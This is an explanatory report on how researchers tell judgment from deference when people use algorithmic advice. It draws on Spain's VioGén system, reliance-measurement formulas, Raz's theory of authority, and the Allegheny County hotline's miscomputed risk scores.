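# Testing whether decision makers defer to algorithms by exposing them to wrong advice

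## Why agreement with an algorithm does not show who is deciding

An *advisory tool* is an algorithm whose score or suggestion a person is formally free to reject. Child welfare hotlines use such tools to rate the danger to a child, courts and probation services use them to estimate whether someone will reoffend, and radiologists use them to mark suspicious spots on a scan. The person sees the output, has other information available, and makes the decision. It is hard to find out whether that person is still judging the case or has in effect left the decision to the tool, and the difference matters a good deal to the people affected.

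How often a person agrees with a tool shows very little about who is deciding. The rate of agreement when the tool is wrong is more informative. Some researchers have measured this during real malfunctions, and others by introducing errors on purpose.

### A 95% agreement rate

Police in Spain use VioGén, a system the government launched in 2007, to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions about the case, and the software converts the answers into a risk level, which helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers may overrule this level, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender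 violence* gives the same figure and traces it to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, concludes from this that the decision "is being left to an algorithm".

The software may be deciding, but the 95% agreement rate can't show that it is. The officer fills in the form, so the score already reflects the officer's own reading of the case, and some agreement would occur even if the officer decided independently. Most cases also get the same answer. The investigation that The Star reprinted put 83% of active cases at little risk, so an officer who rated every woman that way without opening the software would match it, at that coarse level, 83% of the time. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch also both describe officers as able to raise the score. If that is the only change they can make, an officer who thinks a score is too high is counted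 as agreeing with it.

The same reporting contains better evidence of trouble than the agreement rate, because it bears on whether anyone looked into the case. A police union described officers with more than 100 victims each to look after. In the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated low risk seven weeks before her husband killed her, neighbours told reporters that nobody had interviewed them. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the government announced a new version that can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. That change may well improve the scores, but it leaves open who is deciding.

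### Two workers who agree equally often

In a hypothetical example, two hotline workers handle the same 100 calls, and for each call a tool suggests either sending an investigator or closing the case. Worker A covers the tool's score and decides from the file. Because the file and the tool draw on much of the same history, A matches the tool's suggestion in 80 calls. Worker B copies the tool's suggestion without reading the file, except that B sends an investigator on every call about a baby, which contradicts the tool's suggestion in 20 calls. B also agrees with the tool in 80 calls, so a supervisor who sees only the agreement rates cannot tell which worker relies on it.

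In this report, *following* a tool means deciding as it suggests, for whatever reason, and *overriding* it means deciding against its suggestion. Both workers follow the tool in 80 calls and override it in 20. Only B *defers*, which means deciding as the tool suggests because the tool suggests it, in place of one's own assessment of the case. Many people fall between A and B, reading the file and counting the score as one more piece of evidence. They aren't deferring either, as long as their own assessment still affects the decision. How much weight the score deserves depends on how accurate the tool and the worker each are.

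*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person can make their own prediction and that they consult the tool's recommendation before deciding. Without these assumptions, reliance is hard to define. A doesn't consult the recommendation before deciding, and B can't make their own prediction, yet their decisions look the same in the spreadsheet.

Experimenters know that agreement does not show who is deciding, but many still report it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice. Eight reported the share of decisions on which person and AI agreed, alongside better measures. Twenty used the usual remedy, which is to record the person's answer before showing the advice and then let them change it. The analyst can then set aside cases where the first answer already matched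 the advice, because reliance in those cases "cannot be inferred" (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*).

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) also counts acceptance only where the person first disagreed with the AI. For studies that did not collect first answers, it uses a control group that worked without AI. The share of that group whose answers differed from the AI's on a given case measures how much room the AI had to change decisions. Comparing the control group's decisions with those of the group that had AI then measures how much the AI changed them.

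This works well in a laboratory, but a working hotline seldom records a first answer before the score appears, and requiring one would itself make people think harder about the case. That may be a good reason to require it, as Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, recommended for VioGén. In ordinary offices, researchers therefore need another way to distinguish judgment from deference.

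### What changes when the tool is wrong

If a fault reverses the tool's suggestion on 20 of the 100 calls, none of them about babies, Worker A's decisions don't change, because paper still covers the score. A had agreed with the original suggestion on 16 of those 20 calls, so A agrees with the reversed one on only the other four. Worker B copies all 20 reversed suggestions.

| | Worker A (reads the file, covers the score) | Worker B (copies the score) |
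|---|---|---|
| Agreement over 100 calls, tool working | 80 | 80 |
| Agreement on the 20 calls, proper suggestion | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Agreement on the same 20 calls, reversed suggestion | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Agreement over 100 calls, with the fault | 68 | 80 |

While the tool works, judgment and deference lead to similar decisions, because the tool's score and a competent worker's judgment both reflect the facts of the case. When the tool fails, a worker who judges still follows the facts, while a worker who defers follows the score. Even then, the overall agreement rate is a crude measure of who is deciding. It drops from 80 to 68 for A and doesn't change for B, so a manager who didn't know about the fault might conclude that A was the one with the problem.

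A shows *error tracking*, which means following right suggestions more often than wrong ones, and B does not. The comparison must include both right and wrong suggestions, because a worker who rejected everything would avoid all 20 wrong suggestions but also reject the right ones. Following wrong advice in a single case does not prove deference, since A matched the wrong suggestion four times without ever deferring. Error tracking is a sign that someone is using their own judgment, but not that the tool is helping them, because A tracked the tool's errors without ever seeing a score.

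If the fault changes "investigate" to "close" and the worker closes the call, the worker has made an *error of omission*, which means failing to act because the tool gave no warning. This may leave a child in danger. If the fault changes "close" to "investigate" and the worker sends someone out, the worker has made an *error of commission*, which means acting because the tool wrongly recommended it. This puts a family through a needless investigation. There is no reason to expect people to be equally good at catching both errors.

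### Where wrong advice comes from

A *miscomputation* is an unplanned fault that makes a deployed tool show something other than its correct score. The *shown score* is the score or suggestion the decision maker saw, and the *correct score* is the one the tool would have given had it worked as designed. The distinction follows *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of such a fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A miscomputation lets researchers study trained staff making decisions about real families when nobody knows a test is under way. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, nobody could ethically run a trial that fed hotline workers false risk scores. But nobody chose where the errors fell, and outsiders learn of them only when an agency discloses them, which the paper says is rare even though such faults are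 fairly common.

A *planted error* is a wrong suggestion that a researcher or auditor inserts on purpose. The researcher knows which suggestions are wrong and by how much, and can vary the size of the errors. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades videos of teaching, had experts check the system's ratings after the researchers had inserted errors of two, three or four points. The experts disagreed with 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, as well as 10% of the ratings that were fine. They often disagreed with a planted rating but left their own unchanged, so spotting an error and acting on it are separate steps. Experiments with planted errors usually involve lower stakes. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on novices, mostly lay people or online crowd workers.

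### A broken score is not the same as a bad prediction

"Wrong" has been doing double duty so far. A correct score, in the sense above, can still be a wrong prediction about the case.

Suppose a well-calibrated tool gives a family a one-in-ten risk of serious harm, meaning that about one in ten families with that score are seriously harmed. If this family is one of them, the prediction looks bad in hindsight, but the score was still correct. A worker who found nothing alarming in the file and closed the call did nothing unusual. Now suppose the score should have been six in ten, but a database fault dropped the family's earlier reports and lowered it to one in ten. Those reports are still in the file, so a worker who closes this call had access to evidence that contradicted the score.

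*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a related distinction between two ways of grading reliance. In outcome-graded reliance, accepting any recommendation that turns out wrong is a mistake. In strategy-graded reliance, what matters is whether the person deferred when the tool could be expected to do better than they would, whatever the outcome. The paper favours the second, which seems right for forecasts because under the first, every unlucky decision would count as a failure of judgment.

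VioGén shows how hard it can be, outside the classroom, to tell whether risk-rating software has malfunctioned. Of 98 women whose killings a Spanish judicial agency had reviewed, the software had rated 55 at negligible or low risk. This doesn't establish that it malfunctioned on any of them, because homicide is rare and even a well-made tool will put some future victims in its lower bands. Eticas complains that when a woman with a low score is attacked, the people running the system cannot tell whether the error was "a bug or a feature". Low ratings can also come from false inputs. One woman, Luz, told reporters that she repeatedly got low ratings because fear and shame had kept her from telling the police everything. Her ratings were still correct by the definition used here, which requires only that the software ran properly on the information it was given.

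Studies of wrong advice mix different kinds of error. The experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis judge advice against the true answer, whatever the reason it was wrong. Fifteen of them ran an actual AI system, whose wrong suggestions were probably mostly its own bad predictions. Seven simulated one, which let the researchers choose the errors. A real model tends to make mistakes on hard cases, where the person may have nothing better to go on, but a researcher can plant an error in an easy case that anyone who looked would get right. The task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the truth now, with forecasts of behaviour, where some uncertainty is irreducible. If two studies each find that people followed half of the wrong suggestions, the cause could be carelessness in one and bad luck in the other.

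### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is following a tool despite available information that it is wrong. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports on professional pilots in simulated flights and describes the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for looking things up. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a companion experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events, and students using it responded correctly to these 65% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that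 the aid was fallible and their gauges were always accurate. Yet over all 100 events, the students with the aid did somewhat better than those without it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when it does better than people. Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. People who had watched the model perform and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and nearly twice as large on a task about airline passengers. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will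 use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

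## What following a wrong recommendation can and cannot prove

Following one wrong recommendation does not prove deference, since the person might have made the same mistake without the tool. Researchers can separate deference from coincidence over many cases, but they need to do more than count how often people followed wrong advice.

### Two measures and how they come apart

Suppose researchers give two groups of hotline workers the same file, about a family that needs a visit. One group sees a score recommending that they investigate, and the other sees a score recommending that they close the case. In the first group 90% investigate, compared with 40% in the second. Only the score differed between the groups, so it must explain the gap of 50 percentage points. This gap is the *score effect*, or how much the shown score changes the decision while the facts of the case stay fixed.

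Error tracking is the difference between how often people follow right suggestions and how often they follow wrong ones. The first group followed a right suggestion 90% of the time and the second followed a wrong one 60% of the time, so error tracking here is 30 percentage points. That figure is hard to interpret without a model of how people's decisions produce it.

A very simple one will do. There are two possible answers. A person defers to the tool in a share *d* of cases, and in the rest ignores the tool and gets the answer right with probability *a*. Then:

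- agreement when the tool is right = *d* + (1 − *d*)*a*
- agreement when the tool is wrong = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*)

The last term is there because someone who ignores a wrong suggestion can still match it by making the same mistake.

| | *d* | *a* | Agrees with right suggestions | Agrees with wrong suggestions | Error tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge, ignores the tool | 0 | 0.80 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
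| Good judge, defers half the time | 0.5 | 0.80 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Weak judge, ignores the tool | 0 | 0.65 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Coin-flipper, ignores the tool | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Copies every suggestion | 1 | any | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Error tracking, or how much more often a person follows correct recommendations than wrong ones, depends on both deference and skill, so it can't measure deference alone. It equals (1 − *d*)(2*a* − 1), where *d* is the share of decisions the person hands to the tool and *a* is their accuracy on the rest. Two of these people have error tracking of 30 points, but one hands over half the decisions, while the other hands over none and isn't very accurate. The two with no error tracking are someone who copies every recommendation and someone who never looks at the tool and is right half the time.

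Adding the two agreement rates removes the skill. The terms in *a* cancel, the sum comes to 1 + *d*, and therefore:

*d* = (agreement when right) + (agreement when wrong) − 1

For the good judge who defers half the time, *d* is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5. In this model *d* also equals the score effect, which is why the two hotline groups differed by 50 points. Worker A from the earlier example, who covered the score, agreed with 16 of 20 proper suggestions and 4 of 20 reversed ones, so *d* is 0. Worker B copied all 40 suggestions, so *d* is 1.

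### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that right and wrong suggestions fall on equally hard cases. Tools often go wrong on cases that are hard for people too. Someone who never looks at the tool might be right on 85% of the cases the tool gets right, but on only 50% of the cases it gets wrong. They would then agree with 85% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones, and the formula would give a deference share of 35%.

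The same problem appears in real data. *Beyond AI advice* draws on ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos, and pairs up people who had answered without any AI. When the first person disagreed with the AI, the second person's answer matched the AI's in 71% of cases where the AI was right and 53% of cases where it was wrong. The formula gives 24% deference for these rates, even though none of these people had seen the AI's answer.

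An experimenter can avoid this by choosing at random which cases get a wrong suggestion or, better, by showing the same case with a right suggestion to some people and a wrong one to others. A deployed tool's wrong predictions aren't assigned at random, so the cases it gets wrong may be harder ones. A miscomputation may come close to random assignment if the fault was unrelated to how difficult the cases were, but researchers have to check that.

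The model also works only when there are exactly two possible answers. With five possible diagnoses, a doctor who ignores the tool and errs will usually pick a different wrong diagnosis from the tool's. If that doctor is right 80% of the time and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong diagnoses, the formula gives −15%, which is impossible for a share. The formula also measures deference minus defiance, so someone who copies the tool in 30% of cases and does the opposite out of irritation in another 30% gets a *d* of zero. If people defer at different rates to right and wrong suggestions, *d* is a weighted average of the two rates. For a person with 80% accuracy, the rate for wrong suggestions gets 80% of the weight.

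The formula also includes in *d* cases where people read the file, find the evidence evenly balanced and use the score to break the tie. These people aren't deferring, since their own assessment still counts. The formula therefore measures the share of decisions that the suggestion settles, rather than the share in which it replaces someone's judgment.

### Following every error can be the best policy

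Even a correct estimate of *d* doesn't show that anyone did something foolish. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases, a radiologist working without it is right in 80%, their errors are independent, and both possible answers are equally likely to be true. They disagree in 26 of every 100 cases. The tool is right in 18 of those (0.9 × 0.2) and the radiologist in 8 (0.1 × 0.8), so the tool is right in about 69% of disagreements.

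A radiologist who cannot tell hard cases from easy ones faces those same odds every time, and so does best by always accepting the tool's recommendation. This radiologist gets 90 of 100 cases right instead of 80, but scores zero on a test of error tracking because they follow every error the tool makes.

On a scan with an obvious fracture, the radiologist's own accuracy might be 98%, compared with the tool's 90%. The chance that the tool is right and the radiologist wrong is then 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.98, or 9.8%. When the two disagree, the tool is right only about 16% of the time, so the radiologist should override it. The same holds for any case on which the radiologist is more accurate than the tool.

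Decision makers who can tell easy cases from hard ones can gain a lot by following a tool only on the hard ones. Suppose half of all scans are easy and half are hard, and a radiologist is right on 98% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones, while the tool is right on 90% of each. A radiologist who relies on their own reading of the easy scans and follows the tool on the hard ones is right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the radiologist alone and 90% for the tool. Nobody could do better with that information, yet it means following 51% of the tool's wrong suggestions. A headline saying that doctors followed half of an AI's errors would be accurate here, but it would wrongly suggest that they relied on the AI too much.

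The benchmark depends on its assumptions. If the tool and the radiologist are both wrong in 6 cases in 100, rather than the 2 that independence predicts, the tool is right in 14 of the 18 remaining disagreements, or 78%. Shared errors therefore make deferring to the tool more sensible. The rarity of the condition matters even more. If only one patient in ten is ill, and both parties remain equally accurate on ill and healthy patients, the tool is right in just 20% of the disagreements where it raises the alarm and in 95% of those where it gives the all-clear. The radiologist should then be much readier to override an alarm than an all-clear, unless missing an illness does far more harm than a needless recall, as it often does.

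*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives a related result for a person who works with an alarm system. The best policy is to accept weaker evidence of danger when the system has raised an alarm and to demand stronger evidence when it hasn't. Someone who followed this policy perfectly would show a score effect on borderline cases.

People in experiments often defer too little. In the datasets that *Beyond AI advice* pools, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected its answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, and on these figures people ended up with the right answer in only about 52% of them. Although they usually resisted wrong advice, they would have done better, on average, by always accepting the AI's answer. This varied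 by task, though. When judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so always following the AI would have made them less accurate.

This does not excuse every case of following wrong advice. In Skitka's flight simulation, the students who followed wrong directives had reliable gauges, and a glance at them would have given more than enough reason to override the directives. Their best defence would be that checking took more effort than it was worth.

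### When participants don't know the error rate

A tool that errs once in 50 cases produces few errors to analyse, so researchers may be tempted to plant many more. Suppose participants believe that the tool is 90% accurate, but the researcher has made half of its suggestions wrong. If participants are right 80% of the time on their own, the tool is right in only 20% of disagreements. Participants would therefore do best to override the tool whenever they disagree with it, but they haven't been told this, and if the tool were as accurate as they believe, they would do best to always follow it.

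Participants who keep following wrong recommendations are applying a sound rule to a false belief about how often the tool is wrong, and the experimenter may have given them that belief. The formula for *d* still holds, because it describes what people did. But an experiment can show that they relied on the tool too much only if they had some way to learn its real error rate. They could learn it from feedback after each case. An announcement would also work, although people who know that half the suggestions are wrong no longer treat the tool as they would treat an ordinary one at work.

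*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo and colleagues, separates the two possible failures. People may have a wrong belief about how often the AI is right, or they may choose badly given what they believe. Telling people the AI's accuracy may fix a wrong belief, while bad choices may call for better incentives or a procedure that makes people stop and think.

### Separating how much people rely from how well they choose

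Conventional scoring of these experiments uses no such benchmark. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the usual definition, in which accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Guo and colleagues point out that this leads to contradictions. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Researchers then look for the source of the lost accuracy, find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, and conclude that people should have followed the AI less.

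They instead define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then calculate the score of an ideal decision maker, who sees the case and both answers and always picks the answer more likely to be right. Next they calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as the participants did. The drop from the ideal score to this one is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The further drop to the participants' actual score is *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

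Suppose a radiologist and a tool disagree on ten scans, and a careful look at each would favour the tool on six. A radiologist who follows the tool on any six of the ten has no reliance loss, but following it on the wrong six is a failure of discrimination.

The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this barely hurt their performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on questions where they should have rejected them, so telling participants to trust the AI less would have done little good.

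The same paper reanalyses an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrest. Participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer is the standard way to tell whether the AI influenced people or they already agreed with it. The question may therefore bring people's overall reliance closer to the ideal without making them better at spotting errors.

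Signal detection theory makes a similar separation. It describes tasks such as picking out a faint blip on a radar screen, where an observer's hit rate depends on eyesight and also on willingness to say "yes". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the oversight of AI in this way, with inaccurate or unfair outputs as the thing to detect. *Beyond AI advice* builds on their work. It counts following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, in cases where person and AI first disagreed. Two numbers then describe how people use advice:

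- *d′* ("d-prime", unrelated to the *d* of the deference formula) = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)
- *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means that people are better at telling good advice from bad. A positive *c* means a general tendency to reject advice, and a negative *c* means a tendency to accept it. The pooled rates, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong, give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so these people were poor at telling good advice from bad and were generally reluctant to take either.

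Whether people gain more from accepting more advice or from getting better at telling right advice from wrong depends on the task. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, barely better than chance, so people could have gained a great deal just by accepting more advice. On the book reviews, people and the AI were both already accurate, so getting much better at telling right advice from wrong was the more promising way to improve.

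The threshold for a decision, meaning how much evidence people require before they decide, can also shift unnoticed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that this can happen without showing up in accuracy or agreement rates, and that the shift depends on the tool's design. People using "hypothesis-driven" systems, an alternative to systems that recommend an answer, kept thresholds similar to those of people with no AI.

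A low *d′* doesn't necessarily mean someone was careless. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the cues a situation makes available from the overseer's ability to notice them. If the file contains nothing that contradicts the score, even the most diligent worker may have a *d′* near zero. Deference also lowers *d′*. Over all cases, not just disagreements, the good judge in the table who ignores the tool has a *d′* of 1.68, while the equally good judge who defers half the time has a *d′* of 1.03.

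### Weighing a suggestion or letting it replace the file

A worker can weigh the algorithm's score against the file or use the score instead of the file, and both approaches may produce the same statistics. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz emphasized the difference between these approaches in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in an account of when people should obey an authority.

Raz's example is an arbitrator, whom two people ask to consider the arguments on each side of their dispute and decide it. The decision should reflect those arguments. If the parties then weigh it against the same arguments, they count the arguments twice and reopen the question they had asked the arbitrator to settle. On Raz's view, an authoritative directive therefore *pre-empts* the reasons it rests on, so that people should act on the directive in place of those reasons. Quigley (2023) explains the justification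 in *Against Deference to Authority*. The normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act more successfully on the reasons that apply to you by following their directives than by working things out for yourself.

A tool that a worker is free to reject gives no orders, but Raz thought that expert advice on matters of fact pre-empts much as orders do. He argued that giving the expert's view only some extra weight, say by treating it as 20 percent stronger than it seems, would lead to more errors. Where I came round to the expert's view, my error rate would fall to the expert's, but where I still disagreed, it would stay at my own, which is higher. This is close to a verbal version of the 69% calculation, and it depends on the same condition, which Raz states openly, that there is no other relevant information to go on.

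Raz distinguishes *clear* mistakes, which people can spot without redoing the calculation, from *great* mistakes, which are large. Suppose someone adds about thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, it is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a fraction. Another total could be off by thousands, and nobody would find out without redoing the addition. An exception for clear mistakes would therefore not defeat the purpose of authority, but an exception for great mistakes would, because people would have to redo every sum to learn whether it applied.

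Raz allowed that authority might have this limit but did not endorse the idea. *Lack of Authority*, a chapter in a book by the legal philosopher Noam Gur, finds that he was disinclined to accept it. Two decades after allowing for the limit, Raz still held in *The Problem of Authority* that people should conform when a legitimate authority has made a mistake.

Quigley objects that many errors fall between the obvious and the invisible. These "suspicious" errors look wrong enough that the sensible response is to think harder. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks were of little use to the general public, while also wanting to save them for medical staff. People without training in epidemiology could see the tension. In such cases, Quigley argues, a person should look at all the evidence and disobey if confident enough,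 say above 75%. This answers Raz by holding that other information is available, and it corresponds to the scan on which the radiologist is right 98% of the time. Perry had already argued, in *Second-Order Reasons* (1989), that there are more kinds of reasons about which reasons to act on than Raz's all-or-nothing kind.

Gur (2018), in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, makes the related objection that any list of exceptions to pre-emption will depend on how weighty the reasons for disobeying are, which are the reasons Raz wanted people to set aside. But Gur doesn't think open-ended weighing works either, because people overrate their own judgment and bend it towards what suits them. Gur and Quigley both take a middle position, a settled disposition or habit of compliance that strong enough signs of trouble can interrupt.

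Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends the dispute to AI systems that outperform experts. Lange accepts that their outputs deserve a lot of weight but argues that they should not replace the user's own reasoning. A doctor who relies on an unexplained output instead of their own reasoning does not understand the diagnosis, and the output may give no sign that it is wrong, whereas a human expert might hesitate. Lange proposes deferring by default except in four situations: the question lies outside the system's tested domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The fourth exception would cover a hotline worker whose file contains reports that the score left out. But the worker has to open the file to discover this, and deferring by default gives them little reason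 to do so.

Planted errors can provide some evidence in the dispute over whether decision makers weigh a risk score against the case file or let the score replace the file. A researcher could plant a small but obvious error, such as a displayed risk of 101% where the correct score is 99%, and a large one that takes some reading to find, such as 20% in place of 60% because the software dropped convictions listed on page four of the file. Someone who has let the score replace the file will catch the impossible percentage but miss the dropped convictions, while someone who weighs the score against the file has a good chance of catching both. The researcher could also strengthen the evidence against the score step by step. Overrides should then rise gradually if people weigh the score against the file, but stay flat until the error becomes glaring, and then jump, if they let the score replace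 it.

The experts in the *EduPanel* study disagreed more often as the planted errors grew. This could mean they weighed the recommendations against their own judgment, but larger errors may also have been easier to notice. The group's rate of disagreement would also rise steadily if each expert accepted errors up to a personal limit and rejected anything larger, as long as those limits varied.

Weighing and replacement also lead to the same decisions over a wide range of cases. The radiologist who weighs perfectly but can't tell hard scans from easy ones follows every suggestion, and so does a colleague who stopped weighing years ago. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it includes cases where people's own evidence is strong enough to outweigh the tool's advice.

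Records of who opened the file are limited evidence of whether a worker deferred to the score. Quigley notes that, on Raz's account, people may think about the reasons against a directive as long as they don't act on them. One worker might read the file, suspect that the score is too low, and close the call anyway because the tool is usually right. Another might read it, weigh the score heavily along with everything else, and close the call. Their records would be the same, but they differ in what they would have done if the file had been more alarming. To learn that, a researcher needs more cases from the same two workers, or their own explanations of why they closed the call, which may not be accurate.

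## Miscomputed risk scores at the Allegheny County child welfare hotline

From 2016 to early 2019, a software fault gave wrong risk scores to the workers who decide which families the child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, will investigate. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they could look up each family's records. Researchers have since recalculated the scores and compared them with thousands of decisions. This case resembles the example of Workers A and B, except that the fault didn't affect scores at random, which limits what researchers can conclude.

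### What the screeners saw

A call screener at the hotline takes down an allegation, looks up the people involved and recommends whether the county should investigate. State law requires an investigation into any allegation of abuse. For other reports, such as neglect or a parent's drug use, the screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the hotline received 15,768 reports, which the county calls *referrals*, in 2017, and 11,751 of them were discretionary.

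In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. After a screener enters the details of a call, the tool gathers more than 100 facts about each child and family from the county's databases, such as earlier child welfare reports and jail bookings, and turns them into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the risk ranking, so a child who scores 20 is in the 5% at highest risk.

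*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version of the tool, which contained two statistical models. The *placement* model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated. The *re-referral* model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. Each model scored every child included in the call, and the screener saw only the highest score. In the paper's example, an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger one scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15.

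A screener who saw that 15 could not tell which child or which model had produced it. This makes overrides harder to interpret, because a high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling the hotline. Closing such a call despite the score might be good judgment, even if the software had calculated the score correctly.

If any child's placement score reached 18, the tool also displayed the label "mandatory screen-in", called the *flag* below. To *screen in* a referral is to investigate it. The office could still close a flagged case, but only with a supervisor's approval. The flag depended only on the placement model, so a referral could score 19 on the re-referral model and have no flag.

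### Zeros in the database

The errors came from the queries that fetched a family's data while the call was being processed. They sometimes returned zero for counts and yes-or-no items that should not have been zero, so the tool could treat a family with several earlier reports as having none. Before launch, researchers had checked that the county's system reproduced their own scores, but they used historical data, which may be why they missed a problem with live queries.

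The resulting errors were common but mostly small. In a 2022 paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues covering 10,946 referrals after the tool's launch, the shown score was correct in 22% of referrals, too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Only about 10% were off by more than five points. The flag was much less reliable. It was missing from 1,958 (69%) of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried it, and only 41 referrals carried it wrongly.

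Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners were unaware of it. Throughout this time, screeners could open ClientView, a program that displays the county's records on everyone connected to a call, including the reports that the tool had counted as zero. Because screeners could check the correct records themselves, the hotline meets the main condition for a test of automation bias.

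### Screeners did respond to the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues began their 2020 study by checking whether the tool had changed decisions at all, because researchers can learn little about deference from wrong scores if everyone ignores the scores. They compared decisions made before the launch (January 2015 to July 2016) with those made after it (August 2016 to December 2017). They left out referrals without a score (7.5%), those that the law required the county to investigate (19%), and those about families already under investigation (19% of what remained). This left 11,802 referrals, with 27,575 records of individual children.

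The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the tool launched, probably because it investigates as many as its staff can handle. But after the launch, screeners chose more of the referrals with the highest correct scores and fewer with low or middling scores. Among referrals whose correct placement score was at least 18, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp increase in the month of the launch.

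The 2022 paper adds two checks. Decisions in 2015 and in early 2016 tracked the correct score about equally well, so there was no earlier trend to explain the change. The change also appeared among screeners who had handled at least 500 cases both before and after the launch, so new staff can't account for it.

The effect seems to have been strongest for the highest scores. This fits the transcripts in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), in which caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded middling ones.

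The 71% is puzzling because most of the referrals that should have carried the flag didn't display it, yet screeners investigated them more often than before. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these referrals usually still had fairly high scores, and suggest that using the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to a family's history in general. If so, the tool influenced decisions even on calls where its output was wrong, and a before-and-after comparison measures more than the effect of the displayed score.

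### What screeners did with the wrong scores

The clearest result in the 2020 paper comes from referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Screeners investigated almost 60% of these referrals when the score was too low, but about 30% when it was correct or too high. Someone who copied the tool would have treated both groups alike, because their displayed scores were in the same range.

Among referrals in this range that screeners chose to investigate, the county opened a case and offered services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Caution alone therefore doesn't explain the extra investigations.

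Results elsewhere on the scale are consistent with this. Screeners investigated about 30% of the referrals with the lowest shown scores, but very few of those whose correct scores were lowest. They investigated roughly the same share of referrals that should have carried the flag whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

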